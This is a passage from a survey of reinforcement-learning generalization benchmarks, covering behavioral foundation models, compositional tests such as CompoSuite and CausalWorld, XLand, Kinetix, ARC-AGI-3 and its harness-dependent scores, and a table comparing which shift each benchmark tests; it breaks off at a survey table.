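In the published comparison, MOORE leads SM by 17 points. But MOORE was trained with V2, while SM's published score closely matches the score it gets when rerun with V1. When both use V2, SM is slightly ahead.

Reward scale can matter even more when the goal is hidden. RL² did much worse with the V1 reward functions than with V2, while MAML did about equally well with both. McLean and colleagues think this is because RL² receives the raw reward as an input. In ML10 and ML45 that reward is also the main clue to the goal, so rewriting the reward functions changed both the training signal and the information the agent received.

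### New rewards in a familiar environment

In the narrower sense of "zero-shot reinforcement learning", only the reward is new at test time. As *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) explains, the agent first trains on recorded transitions without rewards. It then receives a reward function and must produce a good policy for it without further learning or planning. Researchers call such agents behavioral foundation models.

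Most of these models describe each state s by a list of features φ(s) and assume that any reward is approximately a weighted sum of them:

r(s) ≈ φ(s) · z.

The weights z identify the task. During training, the agent learns a policy for each of many possible z. It also learns the successor features ψ(s, a, z), the expected discounted total of each feature after taking action a in state s and then following the policy for z. The value of the action is then ψ(s, a, z) · z.

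Suppose the features of a walking robot are its forward speed and the height of its torso. (Real models learn their features, which seldom have such clear meanings.) A reward for walking backward has weights z = (−1, 0). If one action leads to expected feature totals of (−40, 90) and another to (10, 95), their values are 40 and −10, so the agent takes the first action.

To find z for a new task, the usual method takes a set of states labelled with their rewards and chooses the weights with the smallest total squared error:

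z* = argmin Σ (rᵢ − φ(sᵢ) · z)².

The labelled states are thus another way of telling the agent its goal, but they have drawbacks. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a small error over all states can hide a large error in the few states with high rewards, which matter most to the policy. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) objects to needing labelled states, because an agent normally has to discover rewards by trial and error. It proposes letting the model try out policies and revise its choice as rewards come in.

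Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, note that this kind of "zero-shot" is by design unsuited to zero-shot generalization in the usual sense, because it relies on reward data from the new task. They also found that behavioral foundation models failed once training covered several grid worlds with different layouts instead of one. Their method, MetaBFM, adds a component that infers the current dynamics from recent steps, and it also learns from ordinary rewards where these are available. At test time, a user can set it either to follow rewards as it learned to in training or to estimate z from the rewards it encounters.

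MetaBFM was trained on 10,000 versions of the two-legged walker with different bodies, joints and friction, all with the same reward for walking forward. It was then tested on new versions with six rewards. On walking forward, MetaBFM matched a standard agent that learns to adapt from rewards, as long as MetaBFM was set to follow rewards too. On walking backward, crouching and walking in a crouch, the standard agent failed to respond to the new reward. MetaBFM, set to estimate z, kept improving well beyond the two episodes it had with each walker in training. This is a good result for new goals and new physics together, but it shows adaptation, not zero-shot generalization, because the improvement came over many test episodes.

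Grigsby and colleagues also tested MetaBFM on Meta-World. It did about as well as the standard method on the 45 training tasks but failed on the five held-out ones in both settings. They then gave all 50 environments a simpler new reward for reaching a hidden target, drawn from positions the robot had visited while exploring. MetaBFM improved steadily over repeated episodes when it estimated z, but its success rate stayed near chance when it followed rewards as in training. It could direct learned movements toward a new target but could not produce the new manipulation skills the held-out tasks required.

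## New combinations of known objects, robots and instructions

Meta-World's held-out tasks require movements that the robot arm never practised. An easier test combines only familiar parts, but in ways the agent has not seen. For example, an agent that has learned to lift a pencil and to find a toy robot might be told to lift the toy robot.

Kirk and colleagues take two terms for such tests from research on language. Systematicity is the ability to recombine known parts and rules, and productivity is the ability to go beyond the length or number seen in training. Suppose an agent has learned to stack coloured blocks in towers of up to three. Building a three-block tower with the colours in a new order tests systematicity, while building a five-block tower tests productivity. An agent could pass the first test and fail the second because small errors in placing each block add up as the tower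 grows.

### Withholding one cell of a grid

The simplest test of systematicity leaves one cell of a grid out of training.

| | Find | Lift | Put on the bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pencil | train | train | train |
| Mug | train | train | train |
| Toy robot | train | train | test |

Every row and every column contains training cells, so the agent knows what the toy robot is and how to put things on the bed. If the whole bottom row were missing from training, the agent would not know what "toy robot" meant, and its failure would not show whether it could recombine things it had learned.

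To test new combinations, a researcher has to set the object and the instruction separately and keep a list of the pairs left out of training. Random seeds, such as those in Procgen, don't let the researcher do either.

Testing on new combinations of known objects, robots and instructions is combinatorial interpolation with unordered values. *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) calls such situations "out-of-combination" and points out that the test states may have no overlap with the training states.

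With eight of the nine cells in training, the test can't distinguish between two explanations for success on the withheld cell. The agent may have learned what "put on the bed" means separately from the objects, and so be able to reuse it with any of them. Or the training cells may cover the grid so densely that the withheld one is only a slight variation on its neighbours, since putting a toy robot on a bed is much like putting a mug there.

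Training on fewer cells of the grid can help show whether an agent has reusable parts or relied on dense coverage. The researcher keeps the same test cell but trains only on the top row and the left column, which still include every object and every instruction. An agent that relied on dense coverage should do much worse, while one with reusable parts should lose little, as long as it gets the same total practice and still masters the training cells.

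### Lifting, putting and "not"

In *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) withheld some pairs of verbs and objects from training in a simulated 3D room. Their agent, a fairly ordinary network with memory, received a first-person view and a written instruction, and chose among 26 actions.

In one experiment, the agent learned to find 43 objects but to lift only 31 of them, mostly household items. When told to lift the other 12, mostly toy vehicles, it succeeded almost every time. In another, it learned to lift about 30 objects and to put about 20 of them on a bed or a tray. When told to put the remaining ten on the bed or tray, it succeeded over 90% of the time.

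The lifting result is weaker than it looks because, as Hill and colleagues acknowledge, lifting in this simulator doesn't depend on the object's shape. An agent could pass by finding the named object and repeating one fixed routine. Putting an object on the bed depends somewhat more on its shape, because the object can catch on the head of the bed.

Negation was harder. The room contained two objects, and the agent had to find the one that was "not a box", so a random guess would be right half the time. The agent practised finding every object by name but practised the "not" instruction with only some of them. The last column below is calculated from the published object lists.

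| Objects used with "not" in training | Training accuracy | Accuracy on 8 held-out objects | Share of all objects used with "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 43% |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 83% |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 93% |

With six objects, the agent went to the object it had been told to avoid more often than not. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned "not a box" as a name for the other training objects. Accuracy rose with the number of objects, but the share of the grid covered rose too, so either could explain the result. A control would hold the share constant, for example by comparing 40 objects out of 80 with 100 out of 200.

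The agent's viewpoint also affected how well it generalized. Hill and colleagues built a smaller putting task with ten objects, of which the agent practised putting only three. On the other seven it scored 63% in the 3D room, but 40% in a flat grid world seen from above. When they made the grid scroll to keep the agent in the centre of the image, the score rose to 60%. Scrolling also hid part of the room, but the agent scored 64% with a window large enough to show all of it, so the benefit came from keeping the agent in the centre, not from restricting its view.

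To test the effect of richer visual input, Hill and colleagues used ten colours and ten shapes. Training included every combination except red and green hats and red and green ice lollies. An agent that moved around the room scored 100% on these four combinations, while a classifier with almost the same network, trained on still images from the start of each episode, scored 80%. Hill and colleagues compare the agent's changing view to data augmentation. The agent could also walk up to the objects, so its views were closer as well as more numerous.

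They concede that a reader could call all of this interpolation. That description fits the colour and shape test best, because training covered 96 of the 100 combinations.

### CompoSuite: 256 tasks from 16 parts

CompoSuite applies the same idea to simulated robot arms. Each task takes one entry from each column, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 tasks.

| Robot arm | Object | Obstacle | Objective |
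|---|---|---|---|
| IIWA | box | none | pick and place |
| Jaco | dumbbell | wall in front of the object | push |
| Panda | plate | doorway in front of the object | place on a shelf |
| Gen3 | hollow box | wall in front of the goal | drop in a trash can |

The agent receives a string of 16 binary digits, one for each part, with the digits for the task's four parts set to 1. The agent can interpret this string even for a new task, because it has seen each digit set to 1 during training, whereas a Meta-World label for a new task has no meaning to it. The agent needs the string because the numerical observations give the positions of the object and the obstacle but not their shapes. The wall and the doorway, for example, stand in the same place but block opposite routes.

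The benchmark's designers trained two kinds of agent with PPO, one a single network for all tasks and the other modular, with a small network for each of the 16 parts. *Robotic Manipulation Datasets for Offline Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which reuses the modular design, describes the four relevant modules as a chain that runs from obstacle to object to objective to robot. The designers measured both agents' success rates on unseen tasks, without further training.

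| Training tasks | Single network | Modular network |
|---|---|---|
| 56 of all 256 | 18% | 8% |
| 224 of all 256 | 41% | 88% |
| 32 of the 64 IIWA tasks | 49% | 12% |
| 56, only one of them pick-and-place | 9% | 1% |

The modular agent's 88% is limited evidence for reusable parts because it comes from the densest training set. Each task has 12 neighbours that differ from it in one part. With 224 training tasks chosen at random, a held-out task has on average 10.5 of its neighbours in the training set. With 56 training tasks, the average falls to 2.6, and the modular agent did worse than the single network. Each module then trains on only about 14 tasks, which may be too few for it to work with modules it wasn't trained with.

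To check whether agents were just reusing what they had learned for a neighbouring task, the designers took the neighbouring policy that worked best on each held-out task and compared its success with the agent's. The neighbouring policy's success explained only 19% of the variation in the agent's success for the single network and 3% for the modular one. The agents therefore probably did not copy one neighbour, though they could have blended several.

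The last row of the table reports a more demanding control. The agents trained on only one pick-and-place task, then had to pick and place with other arms, objects and obstacles, all of which they had seen in other tasks. The single network solved 30% of the new pick-and-place tasks that used the same arm as the training example and 3% of those that used another arm, so what it had learned about picking and placing was evidently tied to one arm.

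A researcher can also withhold every task that combines two particular parts. *A Large Recurrent Action Model* (2024) leaves out all 16 tasks that combine the Panda arm with a wall in front of the object, and trains on the other 240. The agent trains on 94% of the tasks but never sees that arm deal with that obstacle. A random selection of 240 tasks would almost certainly include at least one with that pair.

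### Fewer training tasks, the same test

*Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control* (Pham, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) reduces the training set as described above. It uses ten task lists from the earlier dataset paper, keeping the same 32 test tasks in each list but cutting the training tasks from 224 to 56. A generative model without built-in parts learned from recorded robot movements in the training tasks, then produced artificial data for each test task. A policy then learned from the artificial data.

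This model's success on new combinations depended heavily on how many tasks it was trained on. With more than 182 training tasks, the resulting policies came within 15% of the return of policies trained on real data. They still did well with 98 tasks but fell far short with 56.

Pham and colleagues then tested a model that encodes each part separately and learns how the parts interact. They gave it data from only 14 of the 64 IIWA tasks. On 32 held-out tasks, policies trained on the artificial data it generated reached 55% success after four rounds, 22 percentage points higher than after the first.

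The 55% is not a zero-shot result, because the researchers used the held-out tasks to choose the model's training data. In each round, they ran the new policies in those tasks and added the artificial data that had led to high success to the next round's training set. The policies never learned directly from these runs. Even the first-round figure, about 33%, is for the best of several saved policies, chosen by their performance on the test task.

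Policies trained directly on the 14 tasks and applied unchanged to the new ones allow a stricter comparison. A policy with the new architecture did slightly better than the first-round figure and succeeded almost twice as often as the older modular network. Both were trained on the same tasks, so differences in training coverage can't explain the gap between them. The gap suggests that the new architecture reuses parts better, though most attempts at new combinations still failed.

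### CausalWorld: changing one factor or all of them

*CausalWorld* (Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) lets researchers set each property of a simulation in which a robot pushes and stacks blocks. Every property has two separate ranges, A and B. Floor friction, for example, runs from 0.3 to 0.6 in A and from 0.6 to 0.8 in B. An agent trains with all properties in A. Researchers can then test it with one property drawn from B and the rest from A, or with every property drawn from B.

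| | Friction in A | Friction in B |
|---|---|---|
| Block mass in A | training | new friction |
| Block mass in B | new mass | both new |

With this training set, the bottom right cell tests extrapolation, because neither its friction nor its mass appears in training. If the researcher adds the two cells marked "new friction" and "new mass" to the training set, the bottom right cell tests a new combination instead, like putting the toy robot on the bed. The test levels are the same in both cases, so readers need a record of the training contexts to tell which kind of test it is.

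Ahmed and colleagues also define 12 fixed tests for each type of task, each of which varies some properties and leaves the rest at their defaults. In the pushing task, agents trained without any variation could handle new starting positions for the block but not new target positions. The researchers think this is because the agents had pushed the block all over the floor during training, while the target had never moved. The new starting positions were therefore new contexts but mostly familiar situations. A log of the states the agent visited would show this kind of coverage, which a list of withheld contexts can miss.

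Other agents trained with every property varying at once failed to learn even to push. They may have needed more than 100 million steps, the length of the longest runs. Ahmed and colleagues also suggest that no single strategy may work for all the settings, since the agents could not see the properties that varied. In that case the benchmark would violate the principle of unchanged optimality.

CausalWorld can generate towers of different heights, which would suit a test of productivity. However, Ahmed and colleagues tried three algorithms, and none learned to stack even two blocks. The numerical observation also gets longer with each added block, so a network with a fixed number of inputs can't take in a taller tower. Camera images avoid this problem because they stay the same size.

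### Recent tests with instructions and arithmetic

Some newer tests have too many combinations for training to cover densely. In *Human-like compositional learning of visually-grounded concepts using synthetic environments* (2025), agents trained on some pairs of prepositions and shapes, or determiners and shapes, until they succeeded 80% of the time. They then succeeded at least 76% of the time on held-out pairs. A further test combined determiners and prepositions into 160,000 possible instructions. An agent pretrained on the prepositions succeeded 53% of the time after 100,000 further episodes. If each episode used one instruction, at least 60,000 instructions never appeared in those further episodes. Separate scores for seen and unseen instructions would show how much coverage helped.

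The effect of network design can vary greatly between tasks. *Inductive Biases for Zero-shot Systematic Generalization in Language-informed Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares six designs on three instruction-following tasks. On two of the tasks, every design succeeded at least 98% of the time in testing, so a benchmark with only those two would have shown little difference between the designs. On the third, success ranged from 59% to 98%.

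*Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) cites recent evidence that vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements, can struggle with new combinations of skills they have learned.

Pretrained models also make it harder to tell whether a withheld combination is new, because their earlier training data may have included it. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) includes a check for this. It uses Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The researchers removed every training puzzle with the pattern A/B + C or a longer pattern built from it, such as A/B + C + D. After reinforcement learning, a small language model still used the withheld patterns, first the short one and then the longer ones.

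They then examined the model as it was before this training. It could already write such expressions, but it very rarely used them on the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times the training budget. Reinforcement learning therefore mostly taught the model when to use these expressions.

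## XLand, Kinetix and ARC-AGI-3: very large or novel task spaces

CompoSuite has 256 tasks, few enough to list the ones an agent trained on. Other task spaces are so large that an agent will almost never see the same task twice. *Procgen* had already shown that agents need many levels before they generalize. A very large task space can supply those levels, along with new goals, but it also makes it harder to determine what an agent has not seen.

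### How XLand generates a task

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan et al., 2021) introduced XLand, a simulated 3D environment built at DeepMind. Each task combines a world, a goal for each player, and a set of co-players.

XLand's generator makes a world by arranging floor tiles and ramps on a rectangular grid and scattering objects in three colours and four shapes, such as yellow spheres and black pyramids. Up to three players take part, each carrying a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or returns an object or player to its starting place after three seconds. A grid of 9 × 9 tiles allows more than 10^16 layouts.

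Goals are logical formulas built from simple statements about the world: one thing is near another, an object is on a certain floor, a player is holding or can see something. "And" joins statements into an option, and "or" joins the options into a goal, for example:

(hold a purple sphere AND be near a yellow sphere) OR (see the opponent).

The player earns 1 point at every step where the formula is true and 0 otherwise, so a 900-step episode is worth at most 900 points. Hide and seek can be written as two short formulas, one rewarding the seeker for seeing the hider and the other rewarding the hider when the seeker does not see it. Stooke and colleagues count more than 10^18 different goals that can be built from about 200 basic statements, using three options of three statements each.

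The co-players are other policies, including one that stands still, one that moves at random and several trained agents. Their behaviour affects what happens after each of the agent's actions, so for the agent it is part of the dynamics. XLand therefore varies all four things a context can change: the layout, the lighting, the dynamics and the reward.

At every step the agent receives a first-person image, a signal for whether it is holding something, and the formula for its own goal. This avoids the problem with Meta-World's task labels, because a new formula uses statements the agent already knows. The agent does not receive its reward or the other players' goals, so it has to judge from the image whether its formula is true. Part of its network estimates the value of each option in its formula separately. In one recorded episode, the agent was heading for an orange floor with a pyramid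 when it saw a yellow sphere and switched to the option involving the sphere.

### Choosing the training tasks

Most randomly drawn tasks are too easy or too hard to teach an agent anything. Before accepting a task for training, XLand's training system runs the agent and a random policy on it ten times each. It keeps the task if the agent rarely scores high but usually beats the random policy by some margin, and the random policy does badly. In one example setting from Stooke and colleagues, the system rejects any task on which the agent scores above 450 even once.

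The right thresholds change as the agents improve, so the system trains several agents with different thresholds. It periodically replaces a weaker agent with a copy of a stronger one and slightly alters the copy's thresholds. In one experiment, turning off task filtering lowered the agents' score on the hardest tenth of games by about 65%. XLand's training set depends on the agent, so XLand is an example of the variant in which the algorithm chooses its own training contexts.

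### Scoring by percentiles

Average return is misleading when tasks offer different amounts of reward. Suppose a good player can earn 800 points in one task by standing near a sphere, but only 50 in another, a puzzle that takes most of the episode to solve.

| Agent | Sphere task | Puzzle | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 0 | 400 |
| B | 700 | 50 | 375 |

Agent A has the higher average return although it fails the puzzle completely. Dividing each return by the best known return on that task gives A scores of 1 and 0 and B scores of 0.875 and 1, so B then has the higher average.

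Nobody knows the best possible return on an XLand task, so Stooke and colleagues estimate it from their own agents. For each goal, they take an agent's return against the co-players against which it scores lowest, then divide it by the highest such return that any mixture of their existing agents achieves. Because the score is relative to those agents, an agent can score 100% while playing badly if all the earlier agents also played badly.

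Averaging scores over thousands of games can hide failures, even when the scores are normalized. The researchers instead sort an agent's scores from worst to best and report the percentiles from 0 to 50. A 10th percentile of 0.8 means that the agent scores at least 0.8 on 90% of the games. They rank one agent above another only if it scores at least as high at every one of these percentiles and higher at one or more. Because the percentiles stop at the median, an agent can't make up for widespread failure by excelling at a minority of games. However, many pairs of agents can't be ranked, because each is ahead at some percentile.

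### Zero-shot results in XLand

The researchers trained five generations of agents, each learning partly by imitating the best agent of the previous generation. The first two generations earned reward for switching their goal between satisfied and unsatisfied, which encouraged them to explore, and the later ones trained on the ordinary reward. The test set paired each of 1,678 combinations of world and game with seven co-players, for a total of 11,746 tasks.

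| Best agent of | Games with any reward | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 2 | 91% | 23% | 79% |
| Generation 5 | 95% | 82% | 112% |

The median can exceed 100% because the divisor comes from a fixed set of earlier agents. The first column barely changed while the 10th percentile more than tripled, so most of the later progress came from playing the same games better.

Stooke and colleagues examined the 5% of games in which the final agent earned no reward and concluded that they were impossible, for instance because they required an unwilling opponent to pick something up. The agent earned some reward in all the other games, which is a broad result but an easy standard to meet, since the agent only has to satisfy the goal for one step out of 900.

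It also doesn't extend to a second test set of 42 hand-made tasks, which include versions of capture the flag and hide and seek. The agent averaged 585 points, at least 65% of the best possible return, but never scored on several tasks. In one, it had to build a ramp across a chasm, but it fell in and stayed there. The training worlds contained no pits without an exit, so the agent had never been penalized for walking into one. Similarly, CoinRun agents ran past the moved coin because every training level had shared a feature that the test removed.

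A more impressive case involved a purple pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp, a situation the training generator could not produce. The agent threw objects around until a slab came to rest against the upper floor, then froze the slab in place and climbed it. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent may have been looking for a hidden ramp or may have learned to disturb its surroundings when stuck. This was one selected episode, and the agent failed at tasks that needed several ramps.

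The researchers also trained the agent further on some of the hand-made tasks for 100 million steps, about 30 minutes. Its average score rose from 39% to 77% of the 900-point maximum. An agent trained from scratch for the same time reached 9% and scored zero on most of the tasks. Before the extra training, the first agent averaged 65% across all 42 hand-made tasks, so the ones used here were evidently harder than average.

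### AdA: the first trial and the later ones

In XLand's first version, an agent had one episode to satisfy its goal. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) introduced AdA, an agent that plays the same task several times in a row and can use its memory of earlier trials. The study compared AdA with human players on 30 hand-made tasks that AdA had not trained on. Median scores rose with more trials for both. On most tasks AdA improved at least as quickly as the humans, especially over the first few trials. Across the wider task set, more trials raised AdA's score on over 80% of tasks.

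Only the first-trial score on such a curve is comparable to XLand's 2021 results. Suppose agent A scores 0.6 on every trial, while agent B improves from 0.2 on the first trial to 0.8 on the fifth. Agent A generalizes better without practice, but agent B learns faster. A table of last-trial scores would show only that agent B scored higher.

AdA's later trials, such as the fifth, count as zero-shot only if the designer treats the whole series of trials as one episode, rather than each trial as its own episode. Reporting the score for each trial makes the label unimportant.

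DeepMind did not release XLand's code, so other researchers can't add trials, tasks or agents to these comparisons. The open alternative is XLand-MiniGrid, a fast reimplementation that reduces the 3D world to a flat grid. Researchers can use it to study how agents adapt to many generated tasks, but not to study XLand's vision and physics problems.

### Kinetix: one goal, any machine

Unlike XLand, which varies the goal between tasks, *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman et al., 2024) uses the same goal in every level. The agent must make the green shape touch the blue shape without touching a red one. It receives +1 for success and −1 if the green shape touches a red one, plus a small reward during training for bringing green and blue closer together.

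Kinetix levels vary in their physics. Each level is a two-dimensional scene of circles, polygons, joints and thrusters, and the agent controls every motor and thruster. These parts are enough to build a walking robot, a pinball table or a lunar lander. The agent receives the position, speed, mass, friction and other properties of each part as numbers, so no relevant part of the context is hidden, and one policy could in principle be optimal in every level. The rule is the same in every level, so the agent doesn't need to be told the goal.

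The generator adds parts at random and throws out levels that solve themselves when the agent does nothing. Many of the remaining levels are impossible, and no practical test can identify them in advance. Matthews and colleagues therefore select training levels by learnability,

p(1 − p),

where p is the agent's current success rate on the level. A level that the agent solves half the time scores 0.25, one that it solves 5% of the time scores about 0.05, and one that it always or never solves scores zero. The system repeatedly samples about 12,000 random levels and trains on the 1,024 with the highest values.

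For testing, the researchers built 74 levels by hand and sorted them by number of parts. After 5 billion training steps, agents solved most of the small levels and some of the medium ones without further training. On the large levels, they improved slowly and unevenly. Agents that trained on random large levels without the selection did worse on the hand-made ones than a random policy, so an unlimited supply of levels is evidently not enough if agents can learn from few of them.

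The agent was more useful as a starting point for further training. Matthews and colleagues trained it on each large test level and compared it with agents trained on that level from scratch. The pretrained agent generally learned faster. It also learned to reliably control difficult versions of two walking robots, which it could not do before this extra training and which the agents trained from scratch never did. But on one thruster level, it learned more slowly than an agent trained from scratch.

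In a level called Car-Ramp, a car has to back away from the target to gain enough speed to jump a gap. An agent trained only on this level never reached the target in a billion steps, because the reward for getting closer discourages reversing. The general agent, which had never seen the level, succeeded about 5% of the time, and a little further training made it reliable. Those few successes gave it something to learn from, though 5% would look poor in a table of zero-shot results. The researchers stress that pretraining made an otherwise unlearnable level learnable in only 2 of the 74 cases.

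### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

XLand and Kinetix both give the agent a goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a benchmark of 135 hand-made puzzle games in which the player gets no rules or goal and has to discover both by acting. The games are played on a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells with at most seven kinds of action, and they avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols. 25 games are public and 110 are private, and the designers deliberately made the private games harder and gave them different mechanics.

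The contestants are mostly large language models that companies offer through an online interface, not agents trained for the benchmark. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with that of a fairly efficient human playing for the first time. If the human needs h actions for a level and the model needs a, the level scores

(h / a)²,

with a maximum of 115%. (The printed formula applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%.) A model that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%. Later levels carry more weight: in a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 and the last for 5/15. A model that completes only the first two levels, at half the human's efficiency, gets 5% for the game.

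A score of 5% therefore doesn't mean that a model solved one game in twenty. The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games because at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. This doesn't mean that a typical person can finish them all.

At launch in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the semi-private set, which the foundation uses to test companies' models. In July, the foundation's results page *Claude Opus 5* reported a score of 30.16% for that model. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that passes the game's images to the model, keeps track of earlier moves and sends back the model's actions. The Standard harness is the same for all companies' models, so the 62.7% score is the one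 to compare with other models' scores. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for managing how much of the game's history the model can see.

The same model produced both September scores on the same day, so the 37-point difference does not show progress over time. As with sampled and greedy actions in Procgen, the score measures the network together with the procedure used to run it. Before launch, the foundation had seen a more extreme case on a variant of one public game, where a harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. Outside researchers had built that harness with other public games in mind. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without it.

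The foundation takes the 97.1% as evidence that difficulty seeing the grid is not what holds models back. *DiG-bench* (2026) suggests the opposite. It rewrote five of the public games as text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the official test at launch, cleared every level of all five. The text versions were not exact copies, because some puzzles are spatial, and the public games are easier than the private ones. The two findings are compatible, because a model may be able to play from images once a harness supplies a strategy but find it much harder to discover that strategy from images than from text.

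*VISTA* (October 2026) tests a visual harness on all 25 public games with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The foundation does not accept public-set scores as evidence of general ability, because harness builders can study those games first.

### Why this is not a contextual MDP split

ARC-AGI-3 has a fixed set of test contexts but no defined training set or training budget. Companies do not publish complete lists of what their models trained on, so researchers cannot calculate a generalization gap by comparing training and test returns.

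Keeping the test games private prevents a model from memorizing them, but it doesn't rule out training on similar ones. The foundation believes this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, in which models had to find the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids. It quotes reasoning in which Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's own colour codes, 3 for green and 6 for magenta, although the prompt had mentioned neither the codes nor the benchmark. A company could likewise generate thousands of games in the style of ARC-AGI-3 and train on them. Models became much better at these games, with scores rising from 0.50% to 62.7%, but the scores alone can't show how much of the improvement came from better learning in unfamiliar situations rather than from training on similar games.

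ARC-AGI-3 is also designed to measure how efficiently a player adapts within a game. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced. Adapting across levels would be legitimate under the CMDP definition if the whole game were treated as one episode. But a CMDP test usually scores how much reward a policy collects, whereas ARC-AGI-3 counts every exploratory action against the player. A model that discovers the rules slowly and then plays perfectly can score lower than one that guesses them early and plays a little carelessly.

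### What "held out" means in a vast space

With 200 training levels, a researcher can hold out a level by leaving its seed off the list. In XLand, this would make almost no difference, because two random draws from 10^18 goals will almost never match. A randomly drawn test task is almost certainly new, but it may differ from a training task by only a single tile.

Stooke and colleagues therefore removed the test tasks from the pool, along with all games and worlds within a certain distance of them. They define the distance between two goals as the share of possible situations in which one goal gives a reward and the other doesn't. For example, the statements "near the purple sphere" and "near the yellow sphere" can be true or false in four combinations. These are the distances from the goal "near the purple sphere".

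| Other goal | Combinations where the rewards differ | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| near both spheres | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
| near the yellow sphere | 2 of 4 | 0.5 |
| not near the purple sphere | 4 of 4 | 1 |

An agent that can find a sphere of any named colour needs no new skill to find the yellow one, and avoiding the purple one may be even easier. The measure records only how often two goals disagree, so it doesn't show how much an agent has left to learn. Distances between worlds have a similar weakness. Comparing the height of each tile makes two worlds that differ by one ramp look almost identical, even if removing that ramp cuts off an entire floor. Stooke and colleagues also compare the lengths of the paths through each world, which would detect the change.

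The ARC Prize Foundation's test for duplicate games comes closer to measuring shared skill. Two games are too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than their separate solutions combined. For example, each game might take 100 lines on its own, while a single 100-line program solves both. However, someone has to write the programs, and a cleverer programmer may find a shortcut that makes two games look more alike. Nobody could write such a program by hand for an XLand task played from camera images.

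A test task's distance from the training tasks is separate from whether it lies inside the generator's support, the set of tasks the generator can produce. Kinetix's 74 hand-made levels are all inside the support, but the generator would hardly ever assemble the walking robot by chance, so an agent may never have trained on anything close to it. XLand's floor without a ramp is outside the support, although it differs from ordinary worlds by only one missing piece.

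*Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for both sides of that boundary. They used DiscoGen, their generator of machine-learning research problems, to tune the instructions given to a language-model agent. Instructions tuned on more random problems worked better on test problems inside the generator's support and in whole fields of machine learning left out of the tuning. The experiment tuned prompts rather than training policies by reinforcement learning, but the same design would suit XLand or Kinetix.

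A more direct approach would be to plot an agent's score on each test task against the distance to its nearest training tasks, using several measures of distance. A steep fall in score with distance would suggest that the agent depends on having trained on similar tasks. A flat curve would suggest that its skills transfer to unfamiliar tasks, provided that the distant tasks are no easier than the near ones. The plot requires a record of every training task. Researchers who run the task generator themselves can keep one, but for the models that play ARC-AGI-3, only the companies that trained them could.

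## The benchmarks side by side: which shift each one tests

A good test score supports a conclusion only about the change the benchmark makes between training and testing. The last column of this table gives the strongest conclusion supported by a score well above that of a random policy under the usual protocol. "Sees context" means the agent receives a description of the context, or at least of the part that affects its best action.

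| Benchmark | What varies | Who controls it | Training and test sets | Sees context | Goal changes | Strongest conclusion from a good score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | almost nothing | game's designers | identical | only one context | no | the algorithm can learn this game |
| Sonic | layout | game's designers | 47 levels, then 11 others with further learning | no | no | earlier levels help the agent learn new ones |
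| Procgen | layout, graphics | random seed | 200 or 500 levels, then the full distribution | no | no | the agent can play new levels from this generator |
| CoinRun, moved coin | coin's position | researcher | coin at the end, then anywhere | coin is visible | no | the agent goes to the coin, not just to the end |
| Distracting Control Suite | background, colours, camera | researcher | same kinds of distraction in both | no | no | the agent can learn despite distractions |
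| DMControl Generalization Benchmark | background, colours | fixed test sets | one clean context, then altered images | no | no | the agent tolerates these changes without training on them |
| Packer and colleagues' tasks | physics | researcher | same range or a more extreme one | no | no | the agent copes with physics this far from training |
| CARL | mostly physics | researcher | researcher's choice | optional | rarely | the agent copes with the chosen parameter over the chosen range |
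| Actuator Inversion Benchmark | control direction, physics | researcher | separate contexts, inside and outside the range | depends on method | no | the agent acts correctly when its controls reverse |
| Meta-World ML10, ML45 | task, object positions | fixed task list | 10 or 45 tasks, then 5 others with practice | no | yes | the agent adapts to a new task within 10 episodes |
| Instructions in a 3D room | instruction, object | researcher | new pairs of known parts | yes | yes | the agent can carry out new pairs of known words |
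| CompoSuite | arm, object, obstacle, objective | researcher | new combinations of known parts | yes | yes | the agent can combine these parts in new ways |
| CausalWorld | physics, appearance, goal | researcher | range A, then one or all properties from range B | partly | yes | the agent copes with the properties that changed |
| XLand | world, goal, co-players | generator and researcher | test tasks and close neighbours removed from training | own goal only | yes | the agent is competent across much of this task space |
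| Kinetix | machines, scenes | generator | random levels, then hand-made ones | yes | no | the agent can control new machines made of known parts |
| ARC-AGI-3 | rules, goal | game's designers | private test games, no defined training set | no | yes | the model and its harness work out these games efficiently |

Two benchmarks can vary the same thing and still support different conclusions. For example, the Distracting Control Suite and the DMControl Generalization Benchmark both put videos behind simulated robots, but only the second keeps the videos out of training.

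### What the survey counted

Kirk and colleagues recorded which of the four kinds of variation each of their 55 environments offers.

| Variation | Environments | Share | Environments with no other variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | 42 | 76% | 9 |
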